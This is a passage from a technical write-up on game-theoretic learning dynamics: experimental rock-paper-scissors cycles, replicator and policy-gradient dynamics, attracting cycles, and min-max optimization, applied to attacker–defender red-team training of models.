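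A second experiment tested the theory under more favourable conditions. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), groups of eight played for three minutes at a time, each player against the average of the others, while a coloured map showed which mixtures currently had high payoffs. Each group played under several sets of rules. In some, players could adjust at any moment, either instantly or slowly. In others, they moved in nine-second rounds, with either mixed or only pure strategies. The table compares average play in the main unstable game with the predictions.

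| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| TASP | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 51.1 |
| Continuous, instant | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.8 |
| Continuous, slow | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 49.1 |
| Rounds, mixed | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 49.7 |
| Rounds, pure only | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 50.7 |

The five unstable treatments included a mirror-image version of the game. Statistical tests rejected the Nash frequencies in all five and the TASP frequencies in two. In the mirror-image game, the cycles ran in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts. The theory did less well on the stable game, where cycles should die out but were only smaller.

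Cason and colleagues found weak or no cycles when people played the stable game in rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mistakes in how the original study counted laps and reports significant cycles in all the treatments with rounds.

Averages also hid cycles in a more realistic setting. In *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2020), students and business professionals set prices in markets with six sellers. Prices cycled whether or not the equilibrium was stable under learning. The overall distribution of prices was close to the equilibrium when it was stable, and prices were higher when it was unstable.

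All three experiments use a single population, so they are only indirect evidence about an attacker and a defender. Cason and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jim Engle-Warnick and Ed Hopkins that is closer to that case. In it, fixed pairs played a two-role version of rock-paper-scissors and a zero-sum game. The study found signs of cycling in both games, and some evidence that the cycles were stronger in the game with the unstable equilibrium.

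### How training systems build an average

Averaging is easy in a game with a payoff table, where a strategy is a short list of probabilities. A neural network's strategy is encoded in a huge number of weights, and averaging the weights of several checkpoints does not average their behavior. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, and the resulting network always returns zero. The error can be small when checkpoints are so close together that the output changes almost linearly between them, but checkpoints from opposite sides of a cycle may not be that close.

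Training systems therefore average behaviour instead. In fictitious self-play, each agent has two parts. One uses reinforcement learning to learn to beat the opponent's average strategy. The other learns to imitate a sample of the first part's past actions, and so becomes the agent's average strategy. This compresses the whole history into one model, which is called distillation.

In a task with several steps, the true average picks one past version at random and follows it to the end. Picking a new version at every step could produce sequences that no single version would produce, such as one version's cautious opening followed by another's reckless finish. Imitation avoids this in simple cases, because the training data for each situation come only from versions that reached it, in proportion to how often they did. For this to work, the model must see enough of the earlier steps to tell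 the situations apart.

Policy-space response oracles keep the past versions of each agent as a population. The system plays the versions against one another, records the results in a payoff table, and solves the table for a mixture on each side. It then trains a new best response to each mixture, adds it to the population, and repeats. In the email and web page game, the system might start with a defender that screens email and an attacker that uses email. The attacker's best response is to switch to web pages, and the defender's best response to that is to screen them. The table now contains the whole game, its solution is the even mixture, and no new response does better. With exact best responses, the method always reaches an equilibrium in a finite zero-sum game, though it may have to add every strategy first. The method is not strictly a time average, because it chooses the weights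 by solving the table and can drop useless versions.

The simplest approach is to keep an archive of past opponents. The system saves checkpoints and trains the current model against a random selection of them as well as the latest opponent. If the selection is uniform and the model learns a full best response, this is close to fictitious play. It exposes the defender to old attacks that the latest attacker has stopped using. But the resulting defender is a response to the average attacker and is not itself the average of past defenders, so in matching pennies it would screen only one channel.

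Some learning rules make a separate average unnecessary. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, modify fictitious play so that the players' current strategies, as well as their averages, converge to the set of equilibria.

Otherwise, a developer who wants the average defender has to release either a population, with one member picked at random for each task, or a distilled model. A population takes a lot of resources to store and run. A distilled model takes fewer, but it has to sample its actions. If a distilled defender had learned to screen email 51 percent of the time and the developer set it to always take its most likely action, it would screen only email.

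## Whether two separate learners can have an attracting cycle

The definitions of oscillating equilibrium from evolutionary biology are meant for cycles that attract, so they would not apply if two opponents could produce only neutral cycles. When two learners follow the replicator equations and play only each other, a cycle on which both keep using all their options never attracts. A cycle along the edges of the strategy space, where each player uses almost only one option at a time, can attract, but only if the players' rewards are not exactly opposed.

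### Why no interior cycle attracts

The reason is easiest to see in matching pennies in terms of the players' log-odds, p = ln(x/(1 − x)) and q = ln(y/(1 − y)). As before, each changes at a rate equal to the payoff difference between that player's options:

p′ = 4y − 2

q′ = 2 − 4x

The defender's log-odds change at a rate that depends only on the attacker's mixture, and vice versa. In a small patch of starting states in the (p, q) plane, all states with the same q therefore move sideways at the same speed, so the sideways motion slides rows past one another without stretching or squeezing them. The vertical motion does the same to columns. The area of the patch therefore never changes, though the patch may become long and thin.

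An attracting cycle is impossible when the learning dynamics preserve area, because a band of states around the cycle would have to shrink onto a curve, which has no area. An attracting fixed point is impossible for the same reason.

With more than two options, accumulated payoffs replace log-odds. They are running totals of what each option would have earned so far, relative to one reference option. A player's totals determine its mixture, but how fast they change depends only on the opponent's mixture. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that learning preserves volume in these coordinates for a broad family of learning rules, even if the two players use different rules from that family.

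The same structure limits what an interior fixed point can be. A small change in one player's totals affects only the other player's rate of change, so the eigenvalues at the fixed point come in pairs, λ and −λ. If an eigenvalue has a non-zero real part, its partner's real part has the opposite sign, so some paths move away from the fixed point. Leaving aside borderline cases, a fixed point with two options per player is therefore either a saddle, which paths approach along one direction and leave along another, or a centre, which paths circle. The even mixture is a centre in matching pennies and a saddle in the coordination game.

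This argument doesn't apply with an entropy bonus, which adds −εp to the first equation and −εq to the second. Each player's rate of change then depends on its own mixture, and areas shrink at the rate 2ε.

Play within a role can have a similar effect. In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) study games in which members of a role also play one another. They prove that learning preserves volume if and only if each of these within-role games is equivalent to a zero-sum game. When a role has two options, this means the advantage of one over the other must not depend on how common each is within that role.

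### Poincaré recurrence

Volume preservation rules out attraction in the interior, but it doesn't by itself stop paths from drifting to the edges. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that this drift doesn't happen in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every option. In these games, a quantity stays constant along each path, as V does in matching pennies, and this keeps the accumulated payoff differences bounded.

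Poincaré's recurrence theorem then applies. Suppose we record the position of a small patch of starting states at regular intervals. Every copy of the patch has the same volume, and the region containing them all has a finite volume, so at least two copies must overlap. Running those two back in time shows that a later copy overlaps the original patch. Since this works for any patch, however small, almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its start. A path converging to an attracting cycle from outside it could not do this.

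If the equilibrium leaves some options out, those options die out and play approaches a state that uses only the remaining ones. It may end up on a cycle there, but which cycle depends on where play started. Boone and Piliouras give a single-population example that adds a fourth move, "Fork", to rock-paper-scissors. Fork loses 10 to each of the other moves. If all four moves start out equally common, Fork disappears and the population converges to an even mixture of the other three. If the first two moves instead start with shares of 3/16 and 5/16, Fork still disappears, but the population ends up circling that mixture.

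### Larger steps do not help two opponents

These results are for continuous time, while training moves in discrete steps. In matching pennies, the discrete replicator map only makes play spiral outward, towards the edges. In continuous time, V stays constant because the growth rates of x, 1 − x, y and 1 − y add up to zero. In discrete time, each share's logarithm rises by less than its growth rate unless that rate is zero, so the logarithm of V falls whenever play is away from the centre.

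Dubey and colleagues searched numerically for periodic orbits of this map in two-population games and found none, but could not prove that none exist. For two options per role, there is a short proof, not in their paper, which assumes that the steps are small enough to keep every share between 0 and 1.

- If one player gains by matching and the other by mismatching, a weighted version of V falls at every step, so no path can return to its start.
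- If both gain by matching, then once both favour the same option they move further towards it at every step. Before that, each moves towards its equilibrium share, and the steps are too small to carry both players past the equilibrium at once. The case where both gain by mismatching is the same with one player's options relabelled.
- If a player has an option that is always better, its share only rises.

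Large steps alone therefore cannot give two such opponents a neutral cycle, let alone an attracting one. Boone and Piliouras cite related results for multiplicative weights and gradient descent in zero-sum games, where fixed step sizes drive play to the boundary and can make it chaotic.

### Selten's theorem and its consequences

Selten's result that every ESS in a two-population game is pure supports the same conclusion. A periodic orbit consists entirely of mixed states, so Selten's definition has no natural extension to cycles. Dubey and colleagues concede in their introduction that "extending this definition to periodic orbits in bimatrix games would be inappropriate".

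A weaker definition allows mixed strategies. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reviews several versions. One considers only mutants that appear in both roles at once and requires the residents to do better than the mutants in at least one role. The even mixture in matching pennies passes this test. If mutants use mixtures x and y, those in one role gain (2x − 1)(2y − 1) over the residents and those in the other lose the same amount, so the residents always do better in exactly one role. The even mixture in the coordination game fails because mutants in both roles can gain at the same time.

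The weaker definition thus separates the centre from the saddle in these games, but it doesn't identify an attractor. According to the review, a mixed ESS of a two-population game is never asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics, though it can be under other dynamics.

This is why, in the same group's work on oscillations, members of each role also play against others in the same role. But that adds a source of oscillation unrelated to the other role.

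### An oscillation that needs no opponent

In the group's first two-role example, where play alternates between two states, the only terms linking the roles are 0.09y in the first role's payoff advantage and −0.11x in the second's. The terms within each role, −9.2x and −9.2y, are roughly a hundred times as large.

A simple test, which is not in the paper, is to delete the two links and see whether the oscillation survives. The advantages are then 3.1 − 9.2x and 3.3 − 9.2y, so each role has its own fixed point, at x = 0.337 and y = 0.359. The multiplier there is 1 − 9.2x(1 − x) for the first role, which comes to −1.06, and the same formula gives −1.12 for the second. Both are below −1, so each role overshoots by itself. Iterating the two separate maps gives these results:

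| | Role 1 alternates between | Role 2 alternates between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the links | 0.40 and 0.27 | 0.28 and 0.42 |
| Without the links | 0.387 and 0.278 | 0.266 and 0.433 |

Without the links, both orbits attract, but their relative timing depends on the starting point. The links make one orbit swing wider and the other narrower, and they fix the timing so that one role is high when the other is low.

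The opposite test keeps the links between the roles and deletes the play within each role. The first strategy's advantage in role 1 is then −0.1 + 0.09y, which is negative for every y. Role 1 abandons its first strategy, role 2 adopts its first strategy, and play settles on a pair of pure strategies. In this example, therefore, the contest between the roles does not produce oscillation on its own.

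In a pursuit, one side gains by matching and the other by mismatching, so the two links have opposite signs. The paper's other two worked examples are not pursuits either, because both links are positive, at 0.5 each in one and 2 each in the other.

The orbit in this example depends on both the play within each role and the large steps. In continuous time, play would converge to the equilibrium. The example shows that a two-role system can have an attracting cycle, but it is not evidence that an attacker and a defender would reach one by adapting to each other.

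### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley's three-by-three game from 1964 has an attracting cycle between two opponents. One version is rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1 and a loss or a tie earns nothing. Suppose the first player uses rock and the second uses paper. The first player is losing and switches to scissors. Now the second player is losing and switches to rock, the first switches to paper, and so on. After six switches they are back at rock against paper, and they have never tied.

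One of the players wins at each step of this cycle, so together they earn 1 per round. At the only Nash equilibrium, where both mix evenly, they tie a third of the time and average only 2/3 per round between them. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no such shared gain from avoiding ties, because one player's win is an equal loss for the other.

Suppose a win earns 1, a tie earns 0 and a loss earns −b. Under the replicator equations, the eigenvalues at the even mixture have real parts of ±(1 − b)/6. If b = 1, the game is zero-sum, the real parts are zero, and the mixture is a centre. If b is below 1, one pair of eigenvalues has positive real parts, so small deviations in the corresponding directions grow. In Shapley's game b is 0, and they grow at the rate 1/6.

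An attracting cycle is compatible with volume preservation here because the cycle runs along the edges of the strategy space, which are infinitely far away when measured in accumulated payoffs. A set of starting states can keep its volume in accumulated payoffs as it moves towards infinity, while the corresponding probabilities get ever closer to the cycle.

Each lap also takes longer than the last, because the option that a losing player needs next has a very small share and is slow to recover. If that share grows by a factor of e per unit of time, it takes about 7 units to recover from one in a thousand and about 14 from one in a million. While one option recovers, others fall further, so the next recovery starts from a smaller share.

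Best-response dynamics make the growth easy to calculate. In these dynamics, each player always uses the option with the highest accumulated payoff. Let Tₙ be the time spent at the nth combination in the sequence. A losing player switches when the new option's total catches up with the current one's. The new option has to make up what the current one earned during the previous run, plus the lead that the current one already had when the player adopted it. That lead equals the length of the run three places back, so

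Tₙ = Tₙ₋₁ + Tₙ₋₃

If each run is g times as long as the one before, then g³ = g² + 1, which gives g ≈ 1.47. A lap of six runs is therefore about 9.9 times as long as the previous lap. The equation's other two solutions have a modulus of 0.83, so any irregularity in the run lengths shrinks relative to the runs, and the pattern is attracting.

The result is an attracting cycle but not a periodic orbit, because each lap takes longer than the last. If the first lap takes 10 units of time, the fourth takes nearly 10,000. Someone watching such a run would see long stretches with almost no change and could easily mistake one for convergence.

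### A test for other cycles

Biggar and Papadimitriou turn this kind of calculation into a general test in their 2026 paper on stable limit cycles. The test takes a repeating sequence of pure combinations, where each step is one player switching to increase its own payoff. Between switches, each option's accumulated payoff grows at a constant rate, so a matrix converts the totals at one switch into the totals at the next. Multiplying these matrices gives one matrix for the full cycle.

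The sequence is stable under best-response dynamics if two conditions hold. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix must be real, greater than 1 and strictly larger in modulus than all the others. A path that starts from the corresponding eigenvector must also visit the combinations in the right order and spend some time at each. The conditions are necessary as well, except that in borderline cases the path may spend no time at some combinations. For Shapley's game, the largest eigenvalue is the 9.9 found above.

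Matching pennies fails the test for an attracting cycle. After each cycle of four switches, the accumulated payoffs return exactly to their starting values, so the largest eigenvalues have modulus 1. Play repeats the same sequence, but neighbouring paths stay on their own loops rather than converging.

Changing the stakes in a game with two options per player does not produce an attracting cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou note that every such game with a loop of preferences is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Giving only one player more options doesn't produce an attracting cycle either. They cite Ulrich Berger's result that if one player has two options, almost every path of fictitious play ends at a pure equilibrium or in a loop of four combinations. An attracting cycle between two players who learn by fictitious play therefore requires at least three options for each player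 and rewards that are not opposed.

They also prove that a sequence is stable under the replicator dynamics exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics. The two rules differ mainly near switches, when two options have similar totals and a replicator player still mixes them. As the totals grow, the error over a lap approaches zero, so the same matrix eventually describes both.

The test checks a sequence that someone has already found. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open how hard it is to find a stable sequence, or to determine whether a game has one.

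### Attracting cycles away from the edges

An interior cycle can attract nearby paths only if the learning rule shrinks volume around it, which forgetting does. If accumulated payoffs decay at rate ε, as they do under the entropy bonus, every eigenvalue at the even mixture falls by ε. In Shapley's game, the even mixture then attracts nearby paths if ε is above 1/6 and remains unstable if ε is below 1/6.

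If best-responding players slowly discount old rounds, at rate ε, play follows the same six combinations but the laps stop getting longer, as in the theory behind the TASP. Each lap takes ln(9.9)/ε, or about 2.3/ε, which is about 230 units of time at ε = 0.01.

By the same calculation, a little forgetting can be enough to restore stability when rewards are nearly opposed. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −0.94, the unstable directions grow at a rate of only 0.01, and any ε above 0.01 makes the even mixture attracting again. A developer who sees a slow outward spiral in such a game can stop it with a small bonus, at least near the equilibrium.

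Even exactly opposed rewards allow an attracting cycle if each learner's own habits affect its updates. As an illustration, give each option in matching pennies a bonus of β times its current share, and keep the entropy bonus:

p′ = 4y − 2 + β(2x − 1) − εp

q′ = 2 − 4x + β(2y − 1) − εq

The habit bonus rewards a player for doing more of what it already does. Near the centre, deviations grow at the rate β/2 − ε, so the centre repels if β is more than 2ε. Far from the centre, the entropy bonus is stronger and pushes play back. If β is also below 2, there is no other fixed point. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, smooth motion in a plane that stays bounded and cannot settle at a point must approach a closed loop. At least one loop here attracts. When both bonuses are small and β is about 2.2ε, the loop lies close to the one through 0.2 and 0.8.

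This rule is less contrived than the earlier one that needed each player to know the other's probabilities, because each learner uses only its own payoffs and probabilities. It is still made up, and it shows only that opposed rewards do not by themselves prevent an attracting cycle.

A biological example also relies on added structure. Dawkins's battle of the sexes has neutral cycles under the replicator equations. In 1987, Maynard Smith and Hofbauer published a genetic model of the same contest that has a limit cycle. In the replicator equations, individuals copy each strategy whole. In a genetic model, offspring combine genes from two parents, so the next generation's strategies depend on more than the payoffs of the current ones.

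The table shows what makes attraction possible in each case.

| Case | What makes attraction possible | Long-run behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching pennies, continuous time | Nothing | Neutral cycles |
| Matching pennies, discrete replicator steps | Nothing | Outward spiral to the edges |
| Shapley's game | Rewards that are not opposed | Attracting cycle along the edges, with ever longer laps |
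| Shapley's game with slow forgetting | Rewards that are not opposed, plus forgetting | Attracting cycle with laps of steady length |
| Matching pennies with habit and entropy bonuses | Updates that depend on the learner's own mixture | Attracting periodic orbit |
| First example of Dubey and colleagues | Play within each role, plus large steps | Attracting orbit, even without the other role |
| Genetic battle of the sexes | Inheritance | Limit cycle |

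If two learners with exactly opposed rewards settled into the same cycle from many different starting points, the likely cause would be the learning rule rather than the game. With other rewards, the game itself could be the cause, and the length of each cycle would help show whether the learners were forgetting.

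## Whether results about replicator dynamics hold for gradient-trained networks

The proof that no interior cycle can attract two opponents assumes the replicator equations or closely related ones, as do most of the results about averages and sink equilibria. Developers instead train neural networks by following gradients. The main results still hold under gradient training when each player has two options, but they can fail with more options or with real networks. Gradient training can then have an attracting cycle even when the players' rewards are exactly opposed.

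### Multiplicative weights and policy gradient

A network that chooses among a few options usually computes a number for each one, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its logit. Multiplicative weights raises each option's logit by η times its payoff at every step, where η is the step size. The logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities therefore changes by η times their payoff difference. If each step counts as η units of time, this logarithm changes at a rate equal to the payoff difference, as it does in the replicator equations, so the two rules trace the same path as η shrinks to zero.

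Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradient methods, which move the weights in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, work out what this does to the logits. The logit of an option with probability p and payoff u changes at the rate p(u − ū), where ū is the player's average payoff. Multiplicative weights has no factor p. With two options, let p be the probability of one of them and D its payoff advantage over the other:

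replicator: p′ = p(1 − p)D

policy gradient: p′ = 2p²(1 − p)²D

Policy gradient is half as fast as the replicator dynamics at p = 0.5 and about fifty times slower at p = 0.01. The table shows how long an option with an advantage of 1 takes to climb back to a probability of one half.

| Starting probability | Replicator | Policy gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
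| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

Under the replicator equations, the time an option takes to recover from a low probability p grows with the logarithm of 1/p. Under policy gradient, it grows in proportion to 1/p, so an option whose probability is close to zero may not recover before training ends.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a version of matching pennies in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees the payoff of every option. Its total regret stays nearly constant under multiplicative weights but grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds under policy gradient. Adding a third option that always loses makes policy gradient's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Its average regret then never shrinks, so the guarantee that averages are hard to exploit,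 which depends on shrinking regret, no longer applies.

In ordinary matching pennies, the slower recovery changes the timing of the cycle, but every loop still closes because the policy gradient equations keep 1/(x(1 − x)) + 1/(y(1 − y)) constant. On the loop through x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, x and y each still range between 0.2 and 0.8. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find that their Bayesian version of the replicator dynamics conserves a different quantity, and that its loops in zero-sum games are circles in log-odds.

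Results about time averages are more fragile. The replicator's averages match the equilibrium because payoff differences average to zero over a closed orbit. Under policy gradient, the differences average to zero only after weighting by the option's current probability. With two options per player, a change of variable removes the weights, and Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) prove in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* that the time averages still converge to equilibrium. Hennes and colleagues show that this can fail with three options, using a rock-paper-scissors game where rock's win over scissors counts three times as much as the other wins. The replicator's average reaches the equilibrium, which uses paper 60 percent of the time, but policy gradient's average does not.

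### Neural replicator dynamics

Hennes and colleagues designed neural replicator dynamics, or NeuRD, to remove the extra factor. Policy gradient multiplies each option's advantage by the effect that a change in the weights has on the option's probability. NeuRD uses the effect on its logit instead:

change in weights = η × sum over options of (gradient of the option's logit) × (u − ū)

If every logit is a separate weight, this is exactly multiplicative weights. The change to existing code is a single line.

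In their neural network experiments, small networks learned two simplified poker games and a bidding game called Goofspiel. To test how well the algorithms adapted, the researchers reversed the sign of the rewards partway through training and again later. Across 40 random starts per game, NeuRD converged faster than policy gradient and ended closer to equilibrium in all three games. Both algorithms had an entropy penalty that makes the current strategy converge, so the experiments are evidence about recovery from change rather than cycles.

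NeuRD's faster recovery comes with higher-variance updates when a learner sees only the payoff of the option it tried. An unbiased estimate then divides that payoff by the option's probability. The factor p in policy gradient cancels this division, but NeuRD lacks that factor, so trying an option with probability 0.01 produces an update about a hundred times as large as policy gradient's. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows this higher variance and proposes a method that lies between the two.

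NeuRD's logits can also go to infinity, so Hennes and colleagues stop updating a logit once it passes a limit. This keeps every option's probability above a minimum. In Shapley's game, each cycle takes longer than the last because abandoned options keep getting less likely. Such a limit would stop the cycles from lengthening.

### Other differences between networks and populations

NeuRD brings the logits closer to the replicator dynamics, but a network still differs from a population in other ways that matter for cycles.

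A network's state is its vector of weights, and the probabilities are only its output. Flokas and colleagues study this setup in "hidden games", where a smooth function turns each player's weights into a strategy for an ordinary zero-sum game. When each player has two options and the equilibrium is mixed, gradient training in continuous time is periodic as long as each player can reach its equilibrium probability by following its own gradient path. Discrete steps push the trajectory outward, away from the equilibrium, at least when the function is a sigmoid, the two-option form of softmax.

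If a player's path does not reach that probability, training can stop at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the defender's network has a local optimum where it screens email 30 percent of the time. The attacker shifts to email. The defender's payoff would then rise if it screened email more, but no small change in its weights achieves that. Both players' strategies stop changing, although the defender's exploitability is 0.4.

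A single update also changes many behaviours at once. The proof that learning preserves volume assumes that each player's rate of change depends only on the opponent. In a deep network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the other weights, so the rate also depends on the player's own state. Flokas and colleagues recover volume preservation, and with it Poincaré recurrence, for larger games in which each output has its own weights. A softmax over three or more options doesn't meet that condition, because every logit affects every probability. Without volume preservation, opposed rewards no longer rule out an attracting cycle.

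The list of strategies is not fixed either. A language model gives every possible text some probability, but most texts are too unlikely to be sampled in training, so in practice new attacks keep appearing. The attacker averages zero over each loop of matching pennies, so a new attack that earned 0.1 against every defence would spread under the replicator equations and end the cycle. Under policy gradient, it would spread much more slowly at first.

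Most training software adds momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of past gradients, and many optimisers also adapt each weight's step size to its past gradients. Each update then depends on past gradients as well as the current weights, so two runs with identical weights can move in different directions. Because their paths can cross, the argument that ruled out chaos with two options per player no longer applies. Momentum also makes each player respond to the opponent's past weights. In the xy game, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 with a step size of 0.001 produces circling about as fast as plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.01, but the squared distance from the fixed point grows about 18 times as fast.

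Training estimates gradients from samples, and the sampling errors accumulate on a neutral cycle because nothing pulls the run back to its original loop. In the xy game with alternating steps of 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1 in each gradient, a run that starts on a loop of radius 1 has an expected squared radius of about 3 after 10,000 steps. A cycle that keeps the same width through a long noisy run is therefore more likely to be attracting than neutral.

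Finally, one model may play both roles, as in the system of Liu and colleagues. An update to the attacker then also moves the defender. As an illustration, let p be the defender's log-odds of screening email and q the attacker's log-odds of using it, and let a fraction s of each role's update carry over to the other:

p′ = (4y − 2) + s·k(2 − 4x)

q′ = k(2 − 4x) + s(4y − 2)

Here k is the scale of the attacker's rewards relative to the defender's. The eigenvalues at the centre have real part s(1 − k)/2. When k = 1, this is zero and the test is inconclusive, as it is for two separate models. If k = 3 and s = 0.1, the real part is −0.1 and play spirals inward. If s = −0.1 instead, play spirals outward.

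Liu and colleagues normalise each role's rewards separately, which removes differences in scale between them, and found this critical for training one model on opposite signals. With normalisation, halving every reward only makes the penalty for moving away from the reference model relatively stronger, whereas halving the payoffs in the replicator map can end an oscillation.

### Attracting cycles without a critical point

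When a single network minimises a loss, gradient descent with small enough steps converges under mild conditions to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. With two players, a critical point is a state where both players' gradients are zero. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show how easily training can end up somewhere else. They make a small change to the xy game, in which x minimises and y maximises:

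f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

In continuous time, gradient training follows

x′ = −y

y′ = x + ε(y − y³)

The new term pushes y away from 0 when y is between −1 and 1, and toward 0 when y is farther out. For small ε, these effects balance over a lap at a radius of about 1.15, creating an attracting cycle. The only critical point is the centre, which is repelling.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that plain, alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates all have the same attractors if the step size shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. When an attractor is a cycle, a run that starts close enough to it converges to it with high probability, even with noisy gradients. Extragradient converges to the equilibrium of the game in which one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it, but an arbitrarily small change to the game can prevent this.

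That result depends on the shrinking steps. With a constant step η, extragradient multiplies the squared distance from the centre by about 1 + ηε − η², so the centre attracts when η is larger than ε. But the centre is not an equilibrium, because the maximiser could gain ε/4 by moving from y = 0 to y = 1. At equilibrium, x is 0 and y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, which no single value of y can represent. Averaging the parameters over the cycle also gives the centre. If y is instead drawn at random from the values it takes over the cycle, the maximiser could gain only about ε/12 by deviating.

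*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) covers every algorithm that meets two modest conditions. The algorithm must stop only at critical points and avoid strict maxima, where each player could reduce its own loss by moving in any direction. Letcher constructs a two-player game whose only critical point is a strict maximum, so no such algorithm can converge there. It must either send both losses to infinity or "cycle", by which Letcher means that its path stays bounded without converging. In 1,000 experimental runs, existing methods always cycled.

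In that game, the interaction between the players is zero-sum, but each player also has its own loss term. For an exactly zero-sum game, Letcher proves the narrower result that specific existing methods, including extragradient and optimistic updates, almost surely fail to converge at small enough learning rates. Letcher adds that cycles "may have to be accepted as solutions in themselves", but leaves open whether they arise in generative adversarial networks.

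Neither Letcher's strict maxima nor the centre of Hsieh and colleagues' game is a good place for training to stop. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, constructs a game that has a good stopping point but also an attracting cycle. If the maximiser always gave a best response, the minimiser's loss would be half the minimiser's squared distance from zero, which is easy to minimise. The maximiser has no bad local optima either, because its payoff satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, under which its gradient vanishes only at a best response. Even so, when both players learn at the same speed, nearby paths approach a periodic orbit, and the minimiser stays at least 0.5 from its solution.

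Earlier work showed that training converges if the maximiser's steps are larger than the minimiser's by a factor of order κ². Here κ is the game's condition number, which compares how sharply the gradients can change with the strength of the PŁ condition. Ha proves that no factor of smaller order works in every such game. In a red-team loop, this would mean training the attacker much faster than the defender, but developers don't know κ, and a language model's payoffs may not satisfy the PŁ condition.

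Optimistic updates do not always prevent cycling. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) studies the optimistic form of multiplicative weights in games that are not zero-sum and constructs an exact cycle that the players approach from a particular set of starting points.

*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives another impossibility result. It constructs a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs and three variables per player, in which the points where neither player can gain from a very small change form a closed loop of six edges plus one isolated point. No continuous learning rule that leaves all these points fixed can make the whole set a stable attractor from every start. The theorem covers momentum and other methods with memory, and it holds for a family of nearby games. However, it does not prove that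 training must cycle, because a method can still converge to one chosen point in the set, and the theorem does not cover randomised methods.

### When the eigenvalue test misjudges training

The eigenvalue test describes training very close to one fixed point. If an eigenvalue is beyond the threshold, training will not settle at that point. Hsieh and colleagues prove that, with shrinking steps and noise that acts in every direction, the probability of converging to an unstable point is zero. This is a failure for a developer who needs training to end there. But instability at one point is not evidence that training will diverge or behave unpredictably. In the modified xy game, for example, the centre is unstable but surrounded by an attracting cycle.

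An equilibrium can also pass a local stability test without attracting training from every starting point. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a zero-sum game in which both players satisfy the PŁ condition. The only critical point is an equilibrium with eigenvalues of about −0.25 ± i, so training that starts nearby converges to it. Farther out is a region of neutral cycles, where training circles forever. The proof is for continuous time, and Mourrat expects but does not prove the same for discrete steps.

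Hsieh and colleagues have a related example,

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6

The paper's example has a critical point near (0.08, 0.41) whose eigenvalues have real parts of about −0.04, so it is locally stable. An unstable cycle surrounds the point, and paths that start outside this cycle end on an attracting cycle. The paper describes the critical point as a desirable solution, but it is not an equilibrium. With x held fixed, y = 0.41 is a local minimum of the maximiser's payoff, and moving to about 1.32 would gain the maximiser 0.3. The point is still stable because the eigenvalues depend on both players' motion, and the minimiser's pull toward the point outweighs the maximiser's push away from it.

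The defender stuck at 30 percent would also pass, because its local optimum is stable, so passing does not show that the point is an equilibrium or that training will reach it.

| Game | Fixed point | Cycles | Where training ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching pennies, policy gradient | Inconclusive | Neutral | On the loop where it started, without noise |
| Modified xy game of Hsieh and colleagues | Repels | One attracts | On the attracting cycle |
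| Shielded point of Hsieh and colleagues | Attracts, not an equilibrium | One repels, one attracts farther out | Depends on the start |
| Game of Mourrat | Attracts, an equilibrium | Neutral, farther out | Depends on the start |
| Defender with a local optimum at 30 percent | Attracts, not an equilibrium | None needed | Can end at the fixed point |

The test can also give the wrong answer if applied to the wrong system. In the modified xy game, the centre is unstable in continuous time but stable under extragradient with steps larger than ε. The relevant Jacobian is the one for the update the developer runs, including its step size and any momentum.

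### Following a disturbance through one full turn

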